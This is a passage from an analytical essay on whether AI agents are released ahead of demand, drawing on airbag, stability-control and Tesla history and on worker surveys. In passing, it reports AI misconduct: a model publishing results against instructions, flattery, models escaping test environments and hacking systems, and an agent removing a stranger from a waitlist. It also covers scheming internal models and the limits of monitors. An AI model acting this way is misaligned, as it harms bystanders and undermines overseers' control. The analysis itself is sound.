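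Engineers also learned from GM's cars, though less than one might hope. By early 1977 the cars had travelled over 400 million miles, but Smith (1977), in *Air Bag Update*, judged this too little to support valid statistical conclusions about the benefits. Individual crashes were more informative. According to Invention & Technology, GM's investigators estimated that airbags reduced severe injuries to front passengers by 16 per cent but made lesser injuries 34 per cent more likely. They could often trace the injuries to passengers sitting out of position when the bag struck them. *Restraint Performance of the 1973-76 GM Air Cushion Restraint System* (1988) reviewed the most serious cases and found that many had happened in fairly mild crashes, possibly because the person was too close to the bag.

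Ford had seen the danger of airbags in 1969, when its laboratory tests caused injuries to child-sized dummies that would have been fatal to real children. When airbags became common, they injured and killed people, especially women and children, and manufacturers had to redesign them. Regulators did not approve less powerful airbags until 1997, according to Jalopnik's *GM Introduced Airbags So You Wouldn't Have To Use A Shoulder Belt*. Laboratory tests and road use had both provided warnings two decades earlier, so a lack of early use did not cause the delay.

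### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control brakes automatically when a car begins to slide or spin, which helps the driver keep control. Mercedes-Benz introduced it in 1995. Few drivers could have asked for it, and those it helps may not notice, because the car stays on the road.

Electronic stability control was saving lives in the United States before September 2011, when it became mandatory in all new cars and light trucks. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved Annually by Electronic Stability Control* (2011) estimates that it saved 487 lives in 2007 and 684 in 2009, as the share of vehicles with the system grew. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011-2015* estimates that it saved 896 lives in 2011 and 1,949 in 2015, and more than 7,000 over the five years.

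This is probably the better example of suppliers being right before the public was. Carmakers offered the system first, evidence accumulated, and the government then extended it to everyone. But the evidence took time. Nine years after the launch, NHTSA had to leave stability control out of a 2004 study of life-saving technologies because cars with the system had not yet been on the road enough for a statistical analysis.

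The argument for early release is also stronger for airbags and stability control than for agents. Those two devices exist to prevent injury, so even an imperfect version may save more people than it hurts. An agent that works properly usually saves its user some time, which justifies much less risk to anyone else.

### Which conditions for learning agents meet

Learning by using depends on people noticing faults. In the factories that von Hippel and Tyre studied, each mismatch between machine and workplace produced an obvious symptom, such as a machine that stopped. But they counted only faults that users had noticed and engineers had diagnosed, so they would have missed any that stayed hidden. People using agents will notice some faults but can miss others. A traveller will notice a ticket to the wrong city, but may never learn that the agent overlooked a cheaper ticket. OpenAI found that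 in long sessions each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something that nobody would have approved.

The harm also has to be small or reversible. Developers can correct an agent much faster than GM could have replaced 10,000 airbags. In 2025 OpenAI took only days to withdraw an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users. Reversing what an agent has done is harder. OpenAI's long-running model once published a result outside the company against its instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it. Nobody seems to have been harmed, but closing the post quickly would not have helped if it had contained medical records. Designers put more effort into preventing failures that would be very damaging, as von Hippel and Tyre note of nuclear power stations.

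Someone must also record what goes wrong and act on it. *1974 Accident Experience with Air Cushion Restraint Systems* describes a nationwide network that NHTSA set up to cover any crash in which an airbag inflated, a front-seat occupant was injured or the car needed towing. Agent developers have an advantage because they can log every step an agent takes. But the log does not show what happened to a person who received the agent's email, whereas GM's investigators could find out what had happened to everyone in the car.

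The size of a release should match what the developer still needs to learn. In about a year of GM's trial with 1,000 cars, airbags inflated as intended in nine crashes and once by mistake. This was too little to establish reliability, but enough for GM to risk a limited sale. A developer could likewise offer an agent to its staff, then to volunteers, and then to more people as it fixes the faults they find. Larger releases reveal rarer faults. If 10,000 people each use an agent ten times, there is only about a one in ten chance that any of them will meet a fault that occurs once in a million uses. But common faults will appear in much smaller releases, and a developer that starts with 100 million users exposes far more people to them than necessary.

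## The case that public demand is the wrong thing to watch

Critics and supporters of early release both assume that it matters a great deal when the public gets an agent. Others think the timing matters much less. Some of them argue that people and institutions adopt new technology slowly whatever suppliers release, which limits the harm it can do. Others argue that the gravest risks arise before public release, while AI companies are using their strongest models internally.

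### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform daily life. In a companion guide published in September 2025, they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns methods into products, and diffusion happens as people adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. Narayanan uses software as an example in slides with the same title. The language model is the invention, a code editor with AI built in is the product, and diffusion begins when individuals use it to make simple apps.

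A model can do well on tests and still make a poor product, because the tests measure what it can do, not how reliably it does it. Adoption takes even longer than building a good product, because organizations may have to change how they work before they benefit. Factory owners, for example, gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned the whole factory and changed how they hired and trained workers.

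Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are most dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that Epic, a hospital records software company, made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier looked at about 50 systems that predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and most used simple statistical methods that are decades old. Further delay comes from regulation, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act.

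If this argument is right, it hardly matters whether a hospital asked for an agent before a developer released one, because the hospital will be slow to trust it either way and harm can grow only as fast as use does.

But the sepsis tool doesn't fit this argument well. Epic supplied it through records software that hospitals already had, and hospitals were less cautious about it than they are about new products. They were using it on patients before outside researchers measured how badly it performed.

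### Agents that arrive by software update

Developers deliver many agents as updates to software that organisations already use. Organisations can then skip steps at which they would normally hesitate, such as choosing a supplier, negotiating a contract and installing the software. They still have to learn when to trust an agent and reorganise jobs around it, which is slow work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put more weight on how many hours people use AI than on how many people have tried it. Their argument remains strong for large economic changes, which depend on that slow work.

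Many harms don't depend on public demand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an update gives 200 million people an agent and only 1 per cent of them try it in the first week, once each. An economist would say that hardly anyone had adopted the agent, but if one attempt in 20,000 sends a private file to the wrong person, 100 people have a file exposed that week.

Safety checks also tend to apply to a type of product, not to every place where people use it. A hospital may spend a year evaluating a tool that diagnoses patients, while its email program gains an agent overnight that can read messages about the same patients. A careful IT department can often block such a feature if it knows about it, but a small clinic may have no IT department.

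Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can spread quickly into some areas where mistakes are serious, and say that governments should regulate those areas as they appear. Their example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. This shows that regulators can adapt, though in this case they acted after the crash. Trading firms had adopted the software quickly because they could make money from it without reorganising much else.

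*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the two researchers, objects that a gradual start doesn't prove that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Agents support this objection somewhat, because an agent that writes software can do some of the work of connecting itself to a company's systems, whereas a new kind of motor could not redesign the factory around itself.

### Risks that come before any release

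Other researchers worry about what happens before the public is involved. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the research organisation Apollo Research, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and some may never be released.

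The main incentive is that a developer can use AI to do the work of its AI researchers, who are its scarcest and most valuable employees. Better models speed up research, which produces still better models, so the leading company can extend its lead. It may then prefer to keep its best model to itself, because selling access would help its rivals.

An internal model may also have fewer safeguards than a public one and more permissions, such as access to the code that trains its successor. Stix and colleagues are most concerned about a model that schemes, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides this from them. If staff unknowingly gave such a model research work, or used it in place of safety researchers, it could gradually gain access to more of the company's resources without anyone noticing. In the primer's other scenario, a company whose AI improves very quickly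 in private could build up enough power to threaten democratic institutions before governments understood what had happened.

Neither scenario has occurred. The evidence is better that internal use can affect outsiders in smaller ways. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that in the summer of 2026 models from several companies got out of internal testing environments, and some hacked into real systems. The people who ran those systems were affected whether or not they used agents themselves.

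Demand for agents can also come from inside the companies that develop them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. Some run up computing bills of as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Although their employer pays, this is far stronger evidence of demand than exists for most public agents. The researchers resemble von Hippel's lead users, who build the tools they need. AI developers may therefore have the strongest demand for the most dangerous uses of AI.

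### How much AI research agents already do

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) estimates that the company's model Claude "led" 26 per cent of its internal research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, "leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own, but it at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent.

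Anthropic sorted about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude judged how much of that work was automated. A model grading its own contribution could easily be wrong about the level of automation. But if the method stayed the same, grading errors alone would not easily explain a rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months.

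OpenAI has not published a comparable share, but its second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. In October, agents completed without human help 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users. These figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't measure how much of OpenAI's research agents do. People still set the priorities and decide which systems to release.

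Staff cannot read everything that agents do at this scale. IT之家 reports that one Anthropic monitor checks actions before agents carry them out. In August it checked more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. Another monitor reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people examine roughly the 50 most urgent. A low rate of blocked actions is reassuring only if the monitors catch most of what they should, and they would be most likely to miss scheming.

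Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more AI research necessarily means faster progress. They note that the number of papers has grown enormously, but say it is unclear how much progress this has brought, partly because researchers crowd around the same ideas. The best outside evidence nevertheless suggests that AI is speeding up progress. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect AI to look best on such tasks, so the finding doesn't settle how quickly the rest of the economy will change. But it suggests that the obstacles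 to adoption are much weaker inside an AI company, where the users are experts and can change the product themselves.

Outsiders can check only part of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

### What Anthropic held back

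On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several decisions to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Amodei, 2026). Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the finished model from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well it follows human intentions and values. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

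Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones. Its filters for detecting misuse were "not yet at the standard" that stronger models require, according to the passage Johnson quotes. Within the company, it had limited staff use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. As an experiment, it will now wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making models more capable.

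The 14-day wait may matter more than the six-week pretraining delay. The forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated the effects of both with a mathematical model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, and researchers can still use their existing models. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait as AI took over more of its research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei would like the law to require, would postpone it by about two months.

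These estimates are very uncertain, and they measure only lost time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the pause will have been worthwhile even if it barely delays new capabilities. Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic is giving up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might have finished training some models and be moving its computers to the next stage anyway.

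Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One day's price is weak evidence, but it counts slightly against the idea that investors will punish any company that slows down.

### What these arguments concede

Much of the critics' case holds even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. If slow adoption protects people, a supplier that uses bundling and defaults to speed up adoption weakens that protection. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that their argument does not extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with supporters of early release that society has to learn from experience. They want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI's effects and build resilience, the ability to withstand harm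 and recover from it, and both depend on evidence from real use.

The argument about internal deployment supports the critics' view that competition is dangerous, because competition also leads companies to use their newest models for research as soon as they can. But it also lends some support to early release, because once a model is public, thousands of people with no stake in the company can look for its faults. Stix and colleagues describe internal systems as the ones outside researchers understand least. A developer that delays a release while its own staff keep using the model protects the public from that model's mistakes, but also gives the public less warning of what the model can do.

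## Whether AI agents are in fact ahead of demand

The three views disagree on five questions: whether agents are ahead of demand, whether early release leaves enough time for safety testing, whether users and bystanders have agreed to the release, what developers learn from users who did not ask for agents, and how much leverage regulators keep. Demand comes first because the critics' case depends on it. If most people who have agents went looking for them, few of them fit the critics' description of people who never had a chance to refuse.

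### Four rides and ten million accounts

Uber handled about 320 million rides and food deliveries in the week of Halloween 2026. Agents made by other companies booked four of the rides and 500 of the deliveries, or about one order in 635,000. DoorDash, a food delivery company, said agents had placed perhaps several hundred orders in total. Airbnb takes nearly half a million bookings a day, and its chief executive called the number made through agents "very non-material", Osmonbekov reports.

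These companies have some reason to play down outside agents, because they are building their own AI tools. Uber Eats has one that fills a basket from a photo of a shopping list, and Airbnb plans to introduce a trip-planning agent early in 2027. Uber may also fail to recognise an agent that uses its website exactly as a person would. But TechSpot's *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb reveal how few people are actually using AI* (2026) reports that Uber's chief executive said he hoped for more orders from agents. Uber's count would also have to be too low by a factor of thousands for agents to matter to its business.

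Meta's figures give a very different impression. Its agent, Muse, shops for people and works with their email and calendars. Muse came out on 8 September and reached the top of the App Store within ten days, according to PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta’s AI Woes?* (2026). Veiga's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October. As with ChatGPT, these people chose to sign up.

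However, people with an account may not use Muse regularly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investment analysts in October that about 25 per cent of people who had set up Muse used it on any given day, according to an abridged Chinese translation of the call in Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026). That would be roughly 2.5 million people. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* describes internal data in which more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. Those data may come from before Muse had 10 million accounts, so they can't be used to work out how many people tried it and stopped.

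Zuckerberg also said that shopping was the most common use of Muse, that more than a quarter of users had shopped through it, and that the average order was above $200. Demand in the first week was high enough that Meta had to get the payments company Stripe to raise its credit limits, according to Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026). If Meta's and Uber's figures are both right, people are buying things through agents, but hardly any are using them to order rides or meals.

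### Why agents book so few rides

Uber's chief executive offered a simple explanation, which is that its apps are already quick. A typical customer takes 50 seconds to order a ride and 90 seconds to order food. An agent would save very little of that time, and the customer would still have to tell it what to do and perhaps check the result. This explanation fits Meta's figures quite well, because someone spending $200 may have compared several products first, and an agent can take over that work. (A few expensive flights could also have pulled the average up.)

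Choosing a holiday home takes much longer than ordering a taxi, so the speed of the task can't explain Airbnb's figures. Airbnb's chief executive said that 80 per cent of travellers like researching their trips. For those travellers, an agent that does the research removes something they enjoy.

Distrust probably keeps many people from using agents. Michael Klein of Talkdesk, which makes customer service software, told Fortune that shoppers want to know how an agent will use their card details before sharing them. TechSpot mentions an Australian who asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed the person at the top of the waiting list to make room.

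In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults with experience of AI about 45 tasks from work and everyday life. Respondents who trusted an agent one point more, on a five-point scale, scored about half a point higher on how much of the task they wanted it to do. Worry about privacy made no measurable difference after controlling for trust and other factors. That doesn't refute Klein, because people who worry about their data may trust the agent less for that reason. But distrust is a poor explanation for the behaviour of people who already use Muse to shop, because someone who lets an agent spend $200 is unlikely to be afraid of letting it order a pizza.

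The agents were also new. Muse was less than eight weeks old at Halloween, and Dots, OpenAI's rival product, had been available for about a month. Few people form a habit so quickly, and shops and delivery companies had little time to make their systems work with agents. If newness was the main reason the numbers were low, they should rise steeply during 2027.

Access was limited too. Meta had launched Muse only in the United States and Canada, while Uber's total is worldwide. OpenAI limited Dots to its more expensive subscriptions until 2 December, when it opened them to customers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Even if only one Uber order in 100 came from somebody who had an agent, those people would have placed 3.2 million orders that week and used an agent for about one in 6,300 of them. Limited access therefore accounts for only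 a small part of the gap.

### What workers say they want

Orders cannot show demand for agents that nobody has built yet. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that demand among workers. Between January and May 2025, they surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer-based tasks. The tasks came from a US Department of Labor database that describes what each occupation involves. Workers rated only tasks they knew from their own jobs.

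For each task, Shao and colleagues asked workers to imagine an AI system that could do it completely, and to rate how much they would want it to, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Before answering, workers considered how much they enjoyed the task and whether they feared losing their job. For 46.1 per cent of the tasks, the average rating was above the midpoint of 3, which the researchers count as a positive attitude. Only about 7 per cent of tasks averaged 4 or more, and about 6 per cent averaged 2 or less.

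Workers most often wanted automation to free up time for more valuable work, a reason they gave in 69 per cent of the favourable responses. In arts, design and media, only 17.1 per cent of tasks had a positive rating, and several workers said they would welcome help with the tedious parts of a project but wanted to do the creative work themselves.

Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts how well current agents could do each task. Combining the two ratings gives four zones:

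| | Agents can do the task | Agents cannot yet do it well |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers want automation** | "Green Light" | "R&D Opportunity" |
| **Workers do not want it** | "Red Light" | "Low Priority" |

What agents could do was only weakly correlated with what workers wanted (0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A developer that starts from what is technically feasible will therefore often build something that the people doing the job don't want.

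To see where investment was going, the researchers matched companies backed by Y Combinator, a well-known investor in start-ups, to the tasks their products might perform. Of these matches, 41.0 per cent fell in the two zones of low desire. If the zones divide at the same midpoint, about 54 per cent of all tasks are in those zones, so start-ups that chose tasks at random would have landed there more often. The 41.0 per cent figure is therefore weaker evidence of technology push than it appears. Shao and colleagues also found no significant difference between the zones in the average number of start-ups per task. The start-ups seem to have paid little attention to workers' wishes in either direction, which is still closer to push than to pull.

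An AI model, GPT-4.1 mini, matched companies to tasks using the companies' descriptions of themselves, and it could match one company to several tasks. Some of the 41.0 per cent may be bad matches.

A more basic problem is that workers are usually not the buyers. An accounting firm may badly want an agent that its accountants would prefer not to have, and the firm pays for it. The survey questions were also about a system that could do the whole task, so the answers don't reflect the main reason for refusing a real one, which is that it makes mistakes. A worker who would gladly hand expense claims to a perfect agent may refuse an agent that gets a tenth of them wrong. The answers are therefore closer to what Mowery and Rosenberg would call need than to demand.

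Shao and colleagues acknowledge that workers may also have given guarded answers because they feared for their jobs. Agents have improved so much since early 2025 that some tasks in the "R&D Opportunity" zone have probably moved to the "Green Light" zone.

The study does contain one sign of latent demand. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in December 2024 and January 2025. Shao and colleagues conclude that records of use reflect early adopters and miss demand that people have not yet acted on. This evidence is weaker if few people work in those occupations, because a small occupation will produce little use however much its members want automation.

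### What newer surveys add

*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) uses ratings of 171 tasks by 202 workers, and extends them to about 10,000 more tasks with a language model. Workers associated the tasks that AI is likely to affect with creativity, good feelings and freedom to make their own decisions. Shao and colleagues had found that people were less willing to give up tasks they enjoyed. The two studies suggest that AI is moving into some of the work that people most want to keep.

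Wheeler and colleagues asked a question very similar to Shao's, but about tasks outside the workplace. Between April and July 2026, 289 respondents each rated one task from each of nine areas of life. In about 41 per cent of the answers, people wanted AI to do "a lot" of the task or all of it, and in 16 per cent they wanted it to do nothing. They were least keen on help with mental health and most keen on help with travel.

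The survey's "travel" category includes routine booking as well as the more enjoyable task of choosing where to go, which may explain why its result seems to contradict Airbnb's experience. The median amount respondents would pay for help with a travel task was $3 a month, compared with $5 across all tasks, and in about 30 per cent of all answers they would pay nothing. They would pay the most for help at work, $8.99 a month, although they wanted AI to do less there than in travel. How much of a task people want to hand over is evidently a poor predictor of what they would pay.

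Five dollars a month could be enough to support a business, because each answer concerned a single task, and someone with four such tasks might find a $20 subscription reasonable. But nobody had to pay the amount they named, and the sample leaned towards enthusiasts. About 62 per cent of participants had a positive attitude to AI, and the researchers recruited some participants through their professional and personal networks. A survey of the general public would probably find less demand.

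People also differ in what kind of agent they want. When Wheeler and colleagues asked respondents to describe the agent they wanted in their own words, 66 per cent of the usable answers described help or advice, 48 per cent described the AI carrying out the task itself, and many described both. In 45 per cent of the occupations that Shao and colleagues studied, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. People who want help or a partnership may not want an agent that acts alone.

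### Using AI because the boss said so

Many US employees now use AI at work, but most do not use it every day. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53 per cent used it at least a few times a year in the third quarter, and 16 per cent used it every day. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. The share of employees can be higher than the share of businesses because one large company can employ as many people as thousands of small ones, and because some employees use AI without their employer's involvement.

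These surveys cover every kind of AI, so someone who asks a chatbot to reword an email counts as a user. The figures are therefore an upper limit on the use of agents, which is probably much lower.

They also do not separate people who chose to use AI from people whose employers told them to. An employer that asks for an agent and pays for it has shown demand in the economist's sense, but to an employee the same agent may be as unrequested as one that arrives in a software update. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that studies of workers' preferences mostly ask what people would like AI to do, although others have already chosen the systems many workers must use and the rules about who is responsible for mistakes. Such an employee might use an agent every day and still prefer not to have it. People who pay for an agent themselves, or who keep using it after their employer stops asking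 them to, would provide better evidence of personal choice.

Employers may not be getting what they hoped for either. In the consulting firm McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Companies that see no effect may keep buying because they expect one later or fear being left behind. This is real demand in the sense that companies are paying, but it can disappear quickly if the expected gains don't arrive.

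### Coding agents

The evidence of demand is much stronger for agents that write software. Some programmers were lead users who put together their own agents before they could buy one. Programmers can now choose between commercial coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and open-source agent software, such as OpenClaw, that they install themselves. The effort of installing it is clear evidence that those who do so want an agent.

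They also use coding agents heavily. According to OpenAI's November 2026 report on research acceleration, the company's median researcher uses AI that would cost a customer $2,400 a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI makes the models and doesn't pay list prices, so the figure overstates what the researchers' use costs the company. Spending on the same scale by outside firms would be more convincing evidence. Anthropic's revenue comes from outside customers, but it covers everything the company sells. The Census Bureau's figures offer some further support, since more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms use AI, well over twice the share for all businesses.

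Reid and colleagues explain that software suits agents well because a programmer can run the code and often see within minutes whether it works. Programmers can therefore learn with little effort how far to trust an agent, and developers can use the same kind of check to train the next model. In law, by contrast, only a qualified person can judge whether the work is good, and a long-term plan may have no right answer to compare it with.

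Coding agents show hardly any of the five signs of push. Programmers wanted them, can buy them separately, have to start them deliberately, use them a great deal and pay for them. Coding agents are therefore not ahead of demand, except among programmers whose employers insist on them. Their success is weak evidence about other agents, however, because the people who build agents are programmers themselves and already understood what programmers needed, an advantage they lack when they build an agent for somebody planning a holiday.

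### Shopping agents

The evidence on shopping agents is mixed. Few people seem to have asked for one, but people who use Muse chose to install it, so a default setting cannot explain its popularity. A quarter of them use it on a given day, which is a respectable share for a product less than two months old. Zuckerberg told analysts that people were more than twice as likely to keep using Muse as they had been to keep using Threads, Meta's social network, at the same stage.

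Evidence that users would pay for Muse is missing, since most use it free of charge. Meta intends to earn money by charging merchants a commission on sales and selling subscriptions to people who want the strongest models. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg expects Muse eventually to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's existing apps do. That gives Meta good reason to promote Muse whether or not users would pay for it. In Eastmoney's translation, Zuckerberg also says that Muse will come to Meta's smart glasses in November. Bundling Muse with the glasses will make the number of users weaker evidence of demand.

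For rides, takeaway meals and other quick purchases, agents are clearly ahead of demand, and they may remain so because existing apps leave little to improve. Larger purchases that involve a lot of comparison probably have latent demand for agents, but how much will remain uncertain until users or merchants have paid for the service for a year or two.

### Assistants built into office software

Demand is hardest to judge for assistants built into word processors and email programs, which also show the most signs of being pushed by suppliers. The supplier bundles the assistant and often switches it on by default, so sales of the package can't be used to measure demand for it. Frequent use is also hard to interpret, since some employees open the assistant only because a manager has asked them to. Counting the people who switch such a feature off, as Firefox users can, would include only those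 who disliked it enough to find the setting.

People do need help with office work. Shao's respondents wanted to hand over repetitive tasks, and Wheeler's respondents would pay more for help at work than anywhere else. An assistant that drafts a document for its user to correct is also fairly close to the partnership that many workers prefer. But none of this shows how many people would buy the assistant on its own, and a supplier that bundles it with other products doesn't have to find out.

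Office assistants are therefore probably ahead of demand for most people who have them, although the evidence is weaker than for shopping agents. A company that buys the assistant separately for staff who asked for it is an exception. Suppliers could test this fairly easily by offering the same package with and without the assistant, at different prices, and publishing how many customers chose each.

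## What early release does to safety testing

If critics of early release are right, developers probably test agents less thoroughly when they don't have to persuade buyers first. There is still little evidence about agents, but the records for cars and aircraft are much better because investigators examine crashes and governments publish the findings. Tesla let owners use its driver assistance while engineers were still developing it, whereas Boeing designed the 737 MAX around what airlines had asked for.

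### Tesla's owners as testers

Tesla has sold two driver-assistance systems. Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car in front, and from 2019 Tesla included it in the price of every new car. Full Self-Driving (FSD), which costs extra, also handles turns, traffic lights and city streets. Despite the names, the driver has to supervise both systems and remains responsible.

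In October 2020 Tesla gave a test version called FSD Beta to a small group of owners. By November 2022, when FSD cost $15,000, any North American owner who had bought it could use the beta. By paying for FSD, these owners had shown that they wanted a car that could drive itself, but they received an unfinished system that they had to watch.

The main protection during these tests was the driver, who was supposed to notice the software's mistakes and take over. Tesla had reason to doubt that drivers would. In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash the year before, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention. The board investigates accidents but cannot order recalls. In 2020 it said Tesla was the only one of the six that had not formally replied.

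The road safety regulator NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after several Teslas hit emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, every car it had built with Autopilot. The recall was a software update that gave drivers more warnings and checked their attention more closely.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been in use. Investigators set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot turned out to be off or irrelevant, or the evidence was inconclusive. In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people.

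Investigators worked out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of the frontal crashes. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19. Yet in 82 per cent of the incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the impact or not at all. These drivers had passed Tesla's checks on their attention.

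NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" because Tesla combined weak checks on the driver with a system that drivers could use almost anywhere. If a driver turned the wheel slightly to correct Autopilot, the automatic steering resisted and then switched off. Other makers' systems paused and then came back on by themselves. NHTSA thought that Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" could lead them to trust the system too much.

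Tesla could have discovered much of this before selling cars with Autopilot. It could have put volunteers on a test track, measured how long they looked away from the road and compared several designs. Public use did reveal the problem, as supporters of early release would expect, but six years passed between the NTSB's recommendation and the recall.

### After the recall

In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes and cites preliminary tests of updated cars, the results of which also caused concern. Tesla had told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Two years later the inquiry was still open, according to Reuters (2026).

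NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025, this time into FSD. Reuters' *US probes driver assistance software in 2.9 million Tesla vehicles* (2025) reports that the investigation covered 2.88 million cars and began with 58 reports of traffic violations and crashes. Some cars had driven through red lights, and others had entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic. By December NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and four media reports, some of which may describe the same incidents.

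The agency then asked Tesla for data that could show whether demand affects safety. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) requires Tesla to break down the miles driven with FSD by whether the owner had bought it, subscribed or received a free trial, and to give the same information for each incident. If drivers on free trials have more incidents per mile than those who paid, that would support the critics, but it could also mean that they have had less practice.

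A separate NHTSA investigation concerns FSD crashes in sun glare, fog and dust. In 2021 Tesla began to remove radar from its cars and rely on cameras alone, with software that was supposed to detect when the cameras could not see well. In November 2023 a Tesla using FSD killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla reported this crash in June 2024 and began work on an improvement the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine incidents NHTSA had identified. NHTSA also found that gaps in Tesla's internal data could have led the company to report too few crashes.

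In March 2026 the agency upgraded this investigation, a step it must take before it can seek a recall, and extended it to 3.2 million cars, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The agency was still asking Tesla for information in July.

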